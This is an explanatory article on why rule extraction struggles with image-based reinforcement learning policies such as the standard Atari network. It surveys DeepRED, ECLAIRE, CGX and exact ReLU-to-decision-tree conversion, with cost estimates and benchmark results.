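# Why rule extraction fails on image-based reinforcement learning policies, and what has been tried instead

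## What is rule extraction, and what does an image-based policy network look like?

Rule extraction rewrites a trained neural network as IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A rule consists of tests on some of the network's inputs, called conditions, and the output that follows, for instance "IF input 1 is on AND input 2 is off THEN class A". The first method dates from 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, counted 81 distinct methods since then, most of them suited to shallow networks that sort examples into classes. Most also expect inputs that take a few discrete values.

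The motive for rule extraction has changed little. A network's weights do not show why it gives a particular answer, so it is hard to trust the network on problems that matter. The same worry applies to networks that act, such as those that play a video game from the screen or steer a robot from a camera. But these networks differ a good deal from the ones rule extraction was first developed for.

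### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (here, an image of the screen), takes an action (a joystick move) and gets a reward, which is a number such as the change in the game score. A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes, and a policy network is a neural network that computes this function. Training aims at a high return, the total reward over an episode, which in a video game means one play from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from time $t$ is

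$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $T$ is the step at which the game ends.

Many game-playing networks estimate the value of each action instead of outputting an action directly. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such a network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. The policy computes the value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value. Rules for such a network can predict either the chosen action alone or the values behind it. Rules for the action alone are simpler, but they don't show how close the second-best action's value was.

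### Three ways to get rules out of a network

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed the classification that most later surveys follow. It has five criteria: the form of the rules, how much the method uses the network's internal structure, how well the method carries over to other networks, the quality of the rules, and the amount of computation needed to extract them. Later surveys mostly sort methods by the second criterion, which gives three classes.

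Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output unit, with the units that feed into it as conditions, and then merge these rules until only the network's inputs and outputs remain. DeepRED and ECLAIRE use decision trees to extend this approach to networks with several hidden layers.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the resulting pairs. The classic example, TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995), queries the network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Because pedagogical methods use only inputs and outputs, they work on any architecture. However, the rules need not reflect how the network computes its outputs, since two networks that produce identical outputs through different computations would yield the same tree.

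Eclectic methods use some knowledge of the network's weights or architecture to help a rule learner, but the rules they produce still map inputs directly to outputs. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes one such method, validity interval analysis, which gives units a permitted range of activation and narrows these ranges step by step with linear programming. To test a candidate rule, one assumes that the rule's conditions hold but the output differs from the one it predicts. If no set of activations fits all the ranges, the assumption is impossible and the rule is correct.

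### Extraction on a single neuron

Suppose a unit has three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1. Every input has a weight of 2, and the unit turns on if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a threshold of 3. One active input gives 2, which is too little. Two give 4 and three give 6, and both are enough.

A decompositional method can find this out by trying sets of inputs in order of size. No single input suffices. Each of the three pairs does, so the search returns three rules: IF A AND B, IF A AND C, IF B AND C. The full set of three adds nothing, since any pair inside it already turns the unit on. The three rules then collapse into one:

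IF at least 2 of {A, B, C} are on THEN the unit is on.

This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of its N conditions are true. Alexander and Mozer, who also extracted rules unit by unit, used the same example and pointed out that it is a majority vote. An M-of-N rule is an OR when M is 1 and an AND when M equals N. The form is also compact, since a "5 of 10" rule would otherwise take 252 separate AND rules to write out.

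In real units, training rarely leaves several weights exactly equal. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, therefore grouped a unit's incoming links by similar weight and gave every link in a group the group's average. They then dropped the groups that could not change whether the unit turns on, retrained the thresholds, and wrote out what was left as a rule. In their worked example, a unit has four incoming links with weight 1.1 and three with weight 6.1 after grouping. One strong link plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, while two strong links alone give 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between these totals, so the weak links never affect whether it turns on, and the rule is again "at least 2 of 3".

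The toy unit was easy for three reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of the method. Three inputs have only eight subsets, so the search is trivial. The inputs have names, so anyone who knows what A, B and C stand for can understand the finished rule. The unit also has only two states, on and off.

That last property was already an idealisation in the 1990s. Most networks then used the logistic function, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 3, it gives 0.73 for a sum of 4 and 0.27 for a sum of 2, neither of which is clearly on or off. Towell and Shavlik made the curve steeper by a factor of five or more during extraction. The same sums then give about 0.99 and 0.01, so treating the unit as a switch introduces little error.

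The networks in their experiments also had many named units. One network had to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene. It had 228 inputs, four for each of 57 positions in the sequence, so a rule could contain a condition that a biologist would understand, such as "the nucleotide at position −37 is C". The hidden units had names because a program had built the network from textbook rules about promoters, with a unit for each intermediate concept, instead of starting from random weights. The method depended on these units keeping more or less the same meaning during training. They usually did in the networks examined, but the researchers allowed that this may not hold in general. They called extraction extremely difficult for arbitrarily configured networks, a category that includes policy networks trained from random weights on screen images.

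### How to tell whether the rules are any good

The usual first measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, considered it arguably the most important property of an explanation, since rules that disagree with the network cannot explain it. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares the rules' outputs with the correct answers, so rules with perfect fidelity also reproduce the network's mistakes.

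A high overall fidelity figure can hide poor agreement on the network's errors. On a second DNA problem, finding the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out, Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules matched the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed with it on 95% of the examples it got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. Most of the overall agreement therefore came from examples that both got right, and the rules were least faithful on the network's errors, which a person checking it would most want to understand.

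Readability depends on both the number of rules and their length, which is the number of conditions in each rule, so the two should be considered together. For comparison, Towell and Shavlik ran a plain search over subsets of links on the promoter problem, which produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. At about five conditions per rule, any one rule is easy to read, but few people could hold the whole set in mind.

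Rules extracted from a policy can also be evaluated by their return, which is the reward they collect when they play the game in the network's place. Unlike fidelity, return distinguishes a mismatch with the network that loses the game from one that barely affects it. For Atari games, the relevant measure is normally the game score. Mnih and colleagues set all positive rewards to 1 and all negative rewards to −1 during training, but evaluated their agents on the unmodified games.

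### The standard Atari network

Atari 2600 games are a common test bed for reinforcement learning from images, and the network that Mnih and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015 became the usual architecture for playing them. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this architecture for all of its training algorithms, with changes mainly at the output end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) used it unchanged and restated its dimensions.

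The input is a stack of the last four frames, each shrunk to 84×84 pixels and converted to greyscale, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. The network needs several frames to detect motion. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The agent chooses an action once every four frames and repeats it in between, so at the console's 60 frames a second it makes 15 decisions a second.

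The next three layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at regular intervals across an image. In the first layer, each filter covers a patch of 8×8 pixels in all four frames, so it has 256 weights, plus a constant called the bias. The layer multiplies each pixel value in the patch by its weight and adds up the results, then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats this. The filter fits in 20 positions across and 20 down, which produces a 20×20 grid of numbers called a feature map. Each number counts as one unit, so with 32 filters the layer has 20 × 20 × 32 = 12,800 units.

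All 400 units in a feature map share the same weights, so a filter that responds to a small bright bar responds to it anywhere on the screen, and the network doesn't have to learn a separate filter for each position. Sharing also means the first layer needs only 8,192 filter weights, compared with about 361 million if every unit had a separate weight for every input.

| Layer | Filters | Output | Units | Links into each unit | Receptive field |
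|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 of 8×8, step 4 | 20×20×32 | 12,800 | 256 | 8×8 pixels |
| Convolution 2 | 64 of 4×4, step 2 | 9×9×64 | 5,184 | 512 | 20×20 pixels |
| Convolution 3 | 64 of 3×3, step 1 | 7×7×64 | 3,136 | 576 | 36×36 pixels |
| Dense | none | 512 | 512 | 3,136 | whole screen |

The receptive field of a unit, the part of the input image that can affect it, grows from layer to layer. A second-layer unit takes input from a 4×4 block of first-layer positions, which are four pixels apart, so it depends on a square 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. A third-layer unit takes input from a 3×3 block of second-layer positions, which are eight pixels apart, so its square is 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide. The dense layer is the first whose units depend on the whole screen, because each one receives all 3,136 outputs of the layer before. The final layer outputs an estimated value for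 each action, and there are between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game.

Every hidden unit applies a rectified linear function, or ReLU, to its sum, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that is "off" therefore outputs exactly zero, but one that is "on" can output any positive number, and the layers above use the size of that number.

The 2015 network is old and small, with 21,632 units across its four hidden layers. Its 2013 predecessor had two convolutional layers and 9,248 hidden units, counted the same way. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still teaches the 2013 version and notes that it is simpler than most networks for supervised learning. Some newer policies add attention layers, which mix information between parts of the image in proportions that depend on the image. The 2015 network remains a good test case because anyone can check its numbers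 by hand. If extracting rules takes too much computation at this size, it will take even more on a larger network, though difficulties with what the rules mean may not depend on size.

The simplest unit in this network has 256 incoming links, compared with three for the toy neuron. Its inputs are grey levels, each identified only by a coordinate and a frame number. It is not obvious that this defeats rule extraction, since faster algorithms or a better choice of conditions might overcome some of these obstacles. The open questions are which obstacles are real and what can replace rules where they are.

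## How do layer-by-layer methods work, and what would they cost on an Atari network?

The three-input neuron had eight sets of inputs to try. A first-layer filter in the standard Atari network has 256 inputs, which makes $2^{256}$ sets, or about $10^{77}$. The 400 units in a feature map share weights, so one search covers all of them, but the first layer still requires 32 searches of this size. The search is even larger for each unit in the dense layer, which has 3,136 inputs.

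Limiting the search to small sets doesn't solve the problem. Towell and Shavlik's plain search produced rules of about five conditions each, and a filter with 256 inputs has 8.8 billion sets of five. Few of them would be useful, because a set is sufficient only if it guarantees that the unit turns on regardless of the other inputs. Suppose that half of the filter's weights are +1 and half are −1, each pixel is either on or off, and the unit turns on when its sum exceeds zero. A useful condition then fixes a positively weighted pixel as on or a negatively weighted pixel as off. Guaranteeing that the unit turns on takes 129 such conditions, and there are about $6 \times 10^{75}$ ways to choose them.

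A single M-of-N rule ("at least 129 of these 256 conditions hold") covers every case for this made-up filter, but it would only approximate a trained filter, which has unequal weights and inputs with many grey levels.

Newer methods avoid the search by learning rules from examples. They run recorded inputs through the network, store the activations, and fit decision trees to them. A decision tree compares one number with a threshold at each step, and each path from the top of the tree to an answer is an IF-THEN rule. The amount of computation then depends on the number of examples instead of the number of subsets, and the inputs can take any value.

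### DeepRED and REM-D: trees between neighbouring layers

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) applies this idea to networks with several hidden layers. It builds on CRED, Sato and Tsukimoto's method for networks with one hidden layer.

For each class, DeepRED works as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the output from the activations of the last hidden layer, and turn it into rules.
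3. Take each distinct condition in those rules, such as "hidden unit 2 is above 0.5". Label every example by whether the condition holds, and fit a new tree that predicts this label from the layer before.
4. Repeat step 3 one layer further back each time, until the conditions test the network's inputs.
5. Starting from the output, replace each condition with the rules found for it, until only inputs remain.

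Zilke and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one hidden layer. The first tree gives the rule "IF $h_2 > 0.5$ AND $h_1 \le 0.6$ THEN class 1", where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hidden units. A second tree shows when $h_2 > 0.5$ holds, and it yields three rules:

- IF $i_0 > 0.5$
- IF $i_0 \le 0.5$ AND $i_1 = a$
- IF $i_0 \le 0.5$ AND $i_1 = b$

Here $i_0$ and $i_1$ are inputs. The condition on $h_1$ needs a third tree. If that tree produced two rules, each could combine with each of the three rules above, and the original rule would become six.

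After each merge, DeepRED deletes redundant conditions and rules that contradict themselves (an input can't be both below 0.1 and above 0.2). Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) developed REM-D for breast cancer data in *REM*. It uses the same backward substitution, but it replaces DeepRED's tree learner, C4.5, with the faster C5.0 and merges each pair of layers as soon as their rules are ready. Merging early saves memory. It also requires fewer trees, because a condition removed in one merge needs no tree in the next.

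### Where the number of rules explodes

The substitution step is a problem because it multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and ten rules can replace each condition. These replacements can be combined in any way, so one rule becomes $10^3 = 1{,}000$ rules. In general, a rule with $y$ conditions and $z$ replacements for each becomes $z^y$ rules.

The next layer multiplies the total by even more. If each replacement rule has three conditions, the 1,000 merged rules have nine conditions each. With ten replacements for each condition, every merged rule becomes $10^9$ rules, for a total of $10^{12}$. Getting from the dense layer of the Atari network back to its pixels takes four substitutions. If every substitution involved the same number of replacements and conditions, the total would reach $10^{120}$.

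Real runs stay far below such figures because many of the combinations contradict themselves and many conditions repeat. But most of the remaining rules can still be useless. Zilke and colleagues point out that at most one rule from a tree applies to any given example, so an example can match at most one of the 1,000 rules that replaced the original. If there are more replacement rules than training examples, the surplus rules match no training example. DeepRED and REM-D delete contradictory rules, but they have no step that deletes these unmatched rules.

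The number of trees can also grow exponentially with the number of hidden layers. A tree fitted to $n$ examples can contain up to $n-1$ conditions, and each condition needs its own tree one layer back. With $k$ hidden layers, the worst case is about $n^k$ trees per class. Shams and colleagues give $n^k$ and $z^y$ as the dominant terms in REM-D's computational complexity and acknowledge that these terms can make extraction infeasible on large datasets, although pruning normally avoids the worst case.

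In one experiment, Zilke and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten ones from other digits in MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 images. The network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and 15 hidden units, and 12,056 training examples were available. Of 21 extraction runs, four finished, seven exceeded the memory limit of about 10 gigabytes, and ten exceeded the 24-hour time limit. All four successful runs needed a preliminary step that removed unnecessary inputs. The Atari network has 36 times as many inputs and over 1,400 times as many hidden units.

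These methods can, however, work on networks with many inputs. Shams and colleagues extracted rules from networks with 1,004 inputs, each the expression level of a gene. The median extraction time was under three minutes, the median rule set had 137 rules, and average fidelity was 88.4%. Those networks had two hidden layers, though, and the data covered only 1,694 patients. Zilke and colleagues attributed their time-outs to large training sets, and most of their memory failures to merging rules when the first two layers had produced many.

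Working layer by layer can still be worthwhile. Zilke and colleagues also built a network by hand that computes the parity of eight on/off inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly on inputs it had not used. The same tree learner, given only the network's inputs and outputs, never did better than chance. Parity is hard for a tree because no single input is informative, but the hidden layers had already broken the problem into smaller pieces that a tree could learn. On a problem better suited to decision trees, the black-box approach worked better than DeepRED.

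### ECLAIRE: replace the whole premise at once

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, an algorithm designed to keep the information in the hidden layers without the exponential step. It treats each hidden layer separately.

The method first runs the $N$ training examples through the network and records the network's answers and every layer's activations. For each hidden layer, it then fits a tree that predicts the network's answer directly from that layer's activations. This gives one set of rules per layer, with conditions on hidden units.

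The second step rewrites these rules in terms of the inputs. ECLAIRE takes a rule's whole premise, such as "unit 4 is above 0.2 AND unit 9 is below 1.5 AND unit 30 is above 0.7", and labels each example by whether it holds. It then fits one tree to predict this label from the network's inputs. Every path that ends in "true" becomes a new rule with the original rule's conclusion. Finally, ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and predicts the class with the most matching rules, or a default class if no rule matches.

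In the earlier example, three conditions with ten replacements each gave 1,000 rules. ECLAIRE fits one tree to the combined premise, and if that tree has ten "true" paths, it gives ten rules. A combined premise may need a larger tree than any of its conditions alone, but the tree can't have more leaves than there are examples. Two premises with $N_1$ and $N_2$ replacements give $N_1 + N_2$ rules, whereas two conditions inside one premise give $N_1 \times N_2$ in REM-D. The number of layers also matters less, because ECLAIRE goes straight from each hidden layer to the input, so errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

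The runtime follows from the same facts. A tree fitted to $N$ examples has at most $N$ leaves, so each hidden layer yields at most on the order of $N$ rules. Each rule needs one more tree. C5.0 takes time proportional to $N^2 m$ to fit a tree to $N$ examples with $m$ columns, so $N$ trees take $N^3 m$. With $d$ hidden layers, the total is

$$O(dN^3m)$$

where $m$ is the width of the widest layer, including the input. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues believed this to be the first decompositional method with a polynomial runtime that applies to arbitrary deep networks.

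The drawback is that ECLAIRE's rules no longer trace the computation from one layer to the next. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) also notes that they don't reveal the network's structure. The hidden layers determine the targets that the final trees are fitted to predict, but the trees use only the network's inputs. In this respect, ECLAIRE is closer to the black-box methods than DeepRED is.

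### What the benchmarks found

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks. They split each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn and averaged the results. Every network was a fully connected multilayer perceptron, and the largest had 248 units across five hidden layers. Each run was limited to six hours on a 2016 laptop. DeepRED\* is a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and the black-box baseline is C5.0 fitted directly to the network's inputs and outputs.

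| Task | Method | Fidelity | Rules | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (2 classes) | Black-box baseline | 53.0% | 1 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRED\* | 88.1% | 9,150 | 391 |
| | REM-D | 88.2% | 3,337 | 116 |
| | ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 4 |
| MiniBooNE (2 classes) | Black-box baseline | 94.1% | 151 | 87 |
| | DeepRED\* | 86.4% | 263 | 3,983 |
| | REM-D | 87.3% | 1,182 | 2,981 |
| | ECLAIRE | 94.6% | 1,485 | 2,931 |
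| Letters (26 classes) | Black-box baseline | 60.3% | 468 | 5 |
| | DeepRED\* | 4.1% | 16,203 | 2,849 |
| | REM-D | 4.0% | 13,144 | 1,577 |
| | ECLAIRE | 55.7% | 1,219 | 473 |

The XOR task takes ten numbers between 0 and 1. The answer depends on whether the first two round to different values, and the other eight are noise. As with parity, the black-box baseline learned nothing, and its single rule had no conditions. ECLAIRE produced far fewer rules than the older methods and seldom used the noise inputs. Rule counts for DeepRED\* and REM-D varied widely, with standard deviations larger than their means. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attributed this to the multiplication step, since a small change in one tree multiplies through all the others.

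MiniBooNE is a particle physics dataset with 130,065 recorded events and 50 measurements for each. The three decompositional methods took similar times on it, but the older two, REM-D and DeepRED\*, had to stop splitting a branch once it held less than 2.5% or 3% of the examples to finish within six hours. ECLAIRE could go down to 0.08%. The older methods' rule sets were small because their trees were crude, which also reduced fidelity.

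On MiniBooNE, ECLAIRE's fidelity was half a percentage point higher than the black-box baseline's, but it produced about ten times as many rules and took 34 times as long to run. On an easy task like this one, the hidden layers seem to add little that a tree can't learn from the network's inputs and outputs.

The Letters task, with 26 classes, is more relevant to Atari, where the network chooses among as many as 18 actions. The task's inputs are 16 summary statistics of each letter's image, so the rules still didn't have to handle pixels. DeepRED\* and REM-D did no better than guessing among the 26 letters, and ECLAIRE fell below the baseline. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspected that the number of classes was the cause. With 26 classes, few examples satisfy any one premise, so the second tree has to separate a few positives from many negatives, which decision trees do badly.

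C5.0 was a poor choice for this task. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced it with CART, another tree learner, ECLAIRE's fidelity rose to 85.3% with 3,706 rules. But the black-box baseline rose to 85.2% with only 1,094 rules. The older methods still performed at roughly chance level. ECLAIRE outperformed the baseline when it also treated the inputs as a layer, reaching 88.8% fidelity, but it then needed 4,800 rules.

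Rule extraction can still reach reasonable fidelity with so many classes, but the rule sets become long. Evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of looking inside the network justify the effort.

### Shorter rules from later methods

*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) introduced CGX, a successor from the same Cambridge group that aimed to shorten the rule sets. It replaces the decision trees with column generation, an optimisation technique that can penalise both the number of rules and the number of conditions. CGX starts with rules fitted to the network's inputs and outputs. It then uses each hidden layer to predict where these rules disagree with the network, and adds a correction only if it increases fidelity. If no correction does, the result is the initial black-box rule set.

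CGX's rule sets were much shorter than ECLAIRE's. On MAGIC, another particle physics dataset, ECLAIRE used 392 rules to reach 87.4% fidelity, while CGX reached 91.5% with about seven. On a breast cancer task with 1,000 inputs, both had 94.7% fidelity, but CGX used six rules and ECLAIRE used 48. Unlike ECLAIRE, CGX also produces the same rules each time it runs on the same network.

CGX also has a black-box version, so comparing the two gives a cleaner measure of what the hidden layers contribute. Using the hidden layers added 1.1 points of fidelity on MAGIC, 1.3 on a credit-risk task that was hard for the network itself, and nothing on XOR, where the black-box version already found nearly the exact thresholds. So the black-box approach failed in the earlier XOR tests because of its tree learner, and a better learner could recover the rule without access to the network's internals.

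Hemker and colleagues used only tables of named measurements, with at most about 1,000 columns. They called runtime the key limitation because it depends heavily on the number of hidden layers and input columns. An image network has a great many input columns.

More recent work takes two other approaches. *NeuroRule* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find short rule sets that imitate a network, and it doesn't need the original training data. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that rules fitted after training can't be perfectly faithful to the network, and instead trains networks from which one can read a logical formula directly. That requires a new network, so it doesn't help explain an existing policy.

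Neither the ECLAIRE nor the CGX experiments included a convolutional network. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) extracted M-of-N rules from such networks one layer at a time, but for the internal layers it often found no rules that were both accurate and reasonably simple.

### An estimate for the Atari network

In principle, ECLAIRE could run on the unmodified Atari network. It needs a list of numbers from each layer, so a 20×20×32 block of feature maps would become 12,800 columns. It also needs a label for each example, which can be the action with the highest value. The extracted rules would not give the action values, because ECLAIRE predicts classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues left numerical outputs to future work.

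The runtime bound allows a rough comparison with MiniBooNE. That network had five hidden layers, and its widest layer had 128 units. The Atari network has four hidden layers, and its widest layer is the input, with 28,224 numbers. With the same number of examples, $N$ cancels out, and the ratio of the two bounds is

$$\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{28{,}224}{128} \approx 176$$

MiniBooNE took 2,931 seconds, so 176 times the work would take about six days on the same laptop. This estimate is extrapolated from an asymptotic upper bound, and nobody has measured the actual time. The bound describes how the worst case grows and leaves out constants, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. For instance, most of ECLAIRE's trees are fitted to the network's inputs, and MiniBooNE has only 50 inputs, so scaling by input width instead of the widest layer gives about 15 days.

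Memory might be a tighter limit than running time. A table of 130,065 frames with 28,224 numbers each has 3.7 billion entries. It would fit in the laptop's 16 gigabytes at one byte per entry, but many numerical programs use eight bytes by default, which would take 29 gigabytes.

The number of examples is the larger uncertainty. At 15 decisions a second, 130,065 examples amount to about 2.4 hours of play, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Ten times as much play would multiply the bound by 1,000, from six days to 16 years. But measured growth was much slower. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues halved the MiniBooNE training data, extraction time fell by about half, rather than the seven-eighths expected under a cubic law. If time kept growing in proportion to the data, ten times as much play would take two months on the old laptop, and the work splits easily across processors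 because ECLAIRE handles each layer independently. Halving the data also reduced fidelity by less than half a point, so a smaller sample might be enough.

None of this makes DeepRED or REM-D feasible, because their substitutions still multiply at every layer. For ECLAIRE, an extraction that takes days or even weeks is slow but feasible, and a modern server would shorten it.

The output would be harder to accept. ECLAIRE produced 1,485 rules for MiniBooNE, with about six conditions each, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that the number of rules grew with model and dataset size. On Atari, each condition would compare one pixel in one frame with a threshold, for example "the pixel at row 40, column 12 of the third frame is brighter than 0.3". Shams and colleagues doubted that rules about pixels would be informative and suggested using image patches or higher-level concepts as conditions.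 *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) took a similar approach, using ECLAIRE in a pipeline that first extracts objects from the screen.

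## Can a policy network be converted exactly into a decision tree?

Any network built from ReLU units, including the standard Atari network, has an equivalent decision tree that gives the same output for every possible input. By contrast, the rules that DeepRED, ECLAIRE and CGX extract only approximate the network. Researchers have built exact trees for small policies, but the tree for the Atari network would be far too large to build, and its tests would be too long to read.

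### Why a ReLU network is equivalent to a tree

The activation pattern lists which ReLU units are on and which are off for a given input. As long as this pattern stays the same, each unit just multiplies its sum by a constant, 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. For a network with two hidden layers, leaving out the biases, the output is then

$$y = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x$$

where $x$ is the input, $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ hold the weights of each layer, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ keep the units that are on and set the others to zero. These matrices multiply into a single matrix, so the whole network is one linear function of its input. The biases only add a constant. A different pattern changes $D_1$ or $D_2$ and gives a different linear function.

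Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 10, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2 - 5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 10)$$

The output is $y = 2h_1 - h_2 + 1$, and the policy moves up if $y$ is positive and down otherwise. The equivalent tree first tests whether unit 1 is on and then whether unit 2 is on, which gives four leaves:

| $x_1 - x_2 > 5$? | $x_1 + x_2 > 10$? | Output $y$ | Action |
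|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | $1$ | Always up |
| Yes | No | $2x_1 - 2x_2 - 9$ | Always up |
| No | Yes | $11 - x_1 - x_2$ | Up if $x_1 + x_2 < 11$ |
| Yes | Yes | $x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$ | Up if $3x_2 < x_1 + 1$ |

For the input (9, 3), the hidden units output 1 and 2, so the network's output is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. The last row of the table gives the same result, 9 − 9 + 1 = 1.

Some trees have fewer leaves because some patterns can't occur. Suppose unit 2 turned on only when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeded 16. Unit 1 turns on only when $x_1$ is more than 5 above $x_2$, and $x_1$ can't exceed 10, so $x_2$ must be below 5 and the sum below 15. The two units could then never be on together, so the tree would have three leaves.

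*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives this construction for networks of any depth. Each hidden unit adds one level of tests to the tree. Once a branch fixes which first-layer units are on, multiplying the second layer's weights by that on/off pattern and by the first layer's weights gives effective weights that apply directly to the input. The second layer's tests use these effective weights, so the same unit has different tests in different branches. With $d$ hidden units, the tree has up to $2^d$ leaves.

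The construction also works for convolutional layers, skip connections and recurrent networks. It does not produce a finite tree for smooth functions such as the logistic curve. Aytekin treats these as having infinitely many linear pieces, so even a single unit needs infinitely many branches. The softmax function in attention layers is also smooth, so it rules out an exact finite tree too.

For the simplest demonstration, Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute $y = x^2$ for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. The exact tree had 16 leaves, but many of its tests were redundant. On a branch where $x < -1.16$, for example, there is no need to test whether $x < 0.32$. Removing such tests left five leaves, each with a straight line that approximates part of the curve. A tree this small can be read directly, and its outermost boundaries, at −1.16 and 1, show that the network had not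 learned that the curve is symmetric.

### Removing branches that no input can reach

Building the full tree and then removing impossible branches works for 16 leaves but not for much larger trees. In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, Logemann and Veith describe NN2EQCDT, an algorithm that removes these branches as it builds the tree. They designed it for reinforcement learning policies with fully connected layers.

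Before adding a node, NN2EQCDT checks whether any input could satisfy both the new test and all the tests on the path above it. Each test is a linear inequality, so linear programming can do this efficiently. If no input can, the algorithm leaves out the node and everything below it. The check can also include the known limits of each input. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, the position lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, so the algorithm can drop any branch that needs values outside these ranges.

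Each leaf of the finished tree corresponds to a convex polytope, a flat-sided region of the input space where the network's output is a single linear function of the input.

Logemann and Veith argue for exact conversion because an exact tree covers every permitted input, including those the agent has never encountered. Methods such as VIPER fit a tree to recorded behaviour, so the tree can only reflect situations the agent has already met. The difference matters for power grids, their application, because an operator has to take responsibility for what a controller does in situations that never came up in testing.

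*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar method for policies that choose among a few discrete actions. The method adds branches for a hidden unit only in regions where that unit could be either on or off. When no such unit is left in a region, it compares the outputs and splits the region further if the policy chooses different actions in different parts of it. In the worked example above, this would split the last two leaves into "up" and "down" but leave the first two unchanged.

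For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of this tree grows only polynomially with the width of the network. Chang and colleagues give the bound

$$O\!\left(\frac{2^{a}}{(n!)^{L}}\, w^{\,nL}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $a$ the number of actions, $L$ the number of layers and $w$ the width of the widest hidden layer. The number of inputs appears in the exponent. Mountain Car has two inputs, and CartPole, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, has four. The trees for CartPole grew noticeably faster, which Chang and colleagues attributed to this difference. All their conversions still finished within a minute.

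Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present RENTT, the most recent of these methods, in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. Their theory covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. They compared RENTT's running time and memory use with those of a 2020 implementation and concluded that RENTT is efficient and scales well, but they caution that it may not scale to image tasks.

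### What exact trees have shown about small policies

Mountain Car has only two inputs, so Logemann and Veith could plot the regions and draw the car's path across them. The path starts where the policy's output is low, crosses a region where the output rises steeply, and ends in a region of high output when the car reaches the hilltop. For policies with more inputs, they draw a graph with a node for each region and a link between regions that touch. The links also record how much the neighbouring linear functions differ, which helps find places where a small change in the situation could sharply alter the policy's behaviour.

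They applied this to an agent that keeps the voltage steady in a simulated power grid by adjusting the output of a solar installation. The agent observes the voltage at ten points. Its graph had two regions, and almost all the simulated data fell into one. For that data, the network computed two weighted sums of the voltages, one for each setting it controlled. A later step converted these sums into the settings.

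For reactive power, one of the two settings, the largest weight was on the voltage at the solar installation's own connection point. Logemann and Veith noted that simple conventional controllers also use this voltage, and concluded that the agent had learned something about the layout of the grid. The evidence is fairly weak because the three largest weights were nearly equal (0.019, 0.018 and 0.018) and the voltages rose and fell together, so quite different weights could have produced similar behaviour.

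Another reason the graph was small is that Logemann and Veith restricted the inputs to a box around the simulated data. The conversion is exact everywhere inside that box, including at points the agent never visited, but it doesn't cover anything outside. The restriction therefore removes some of the coverage that was the main argument for exact trees.

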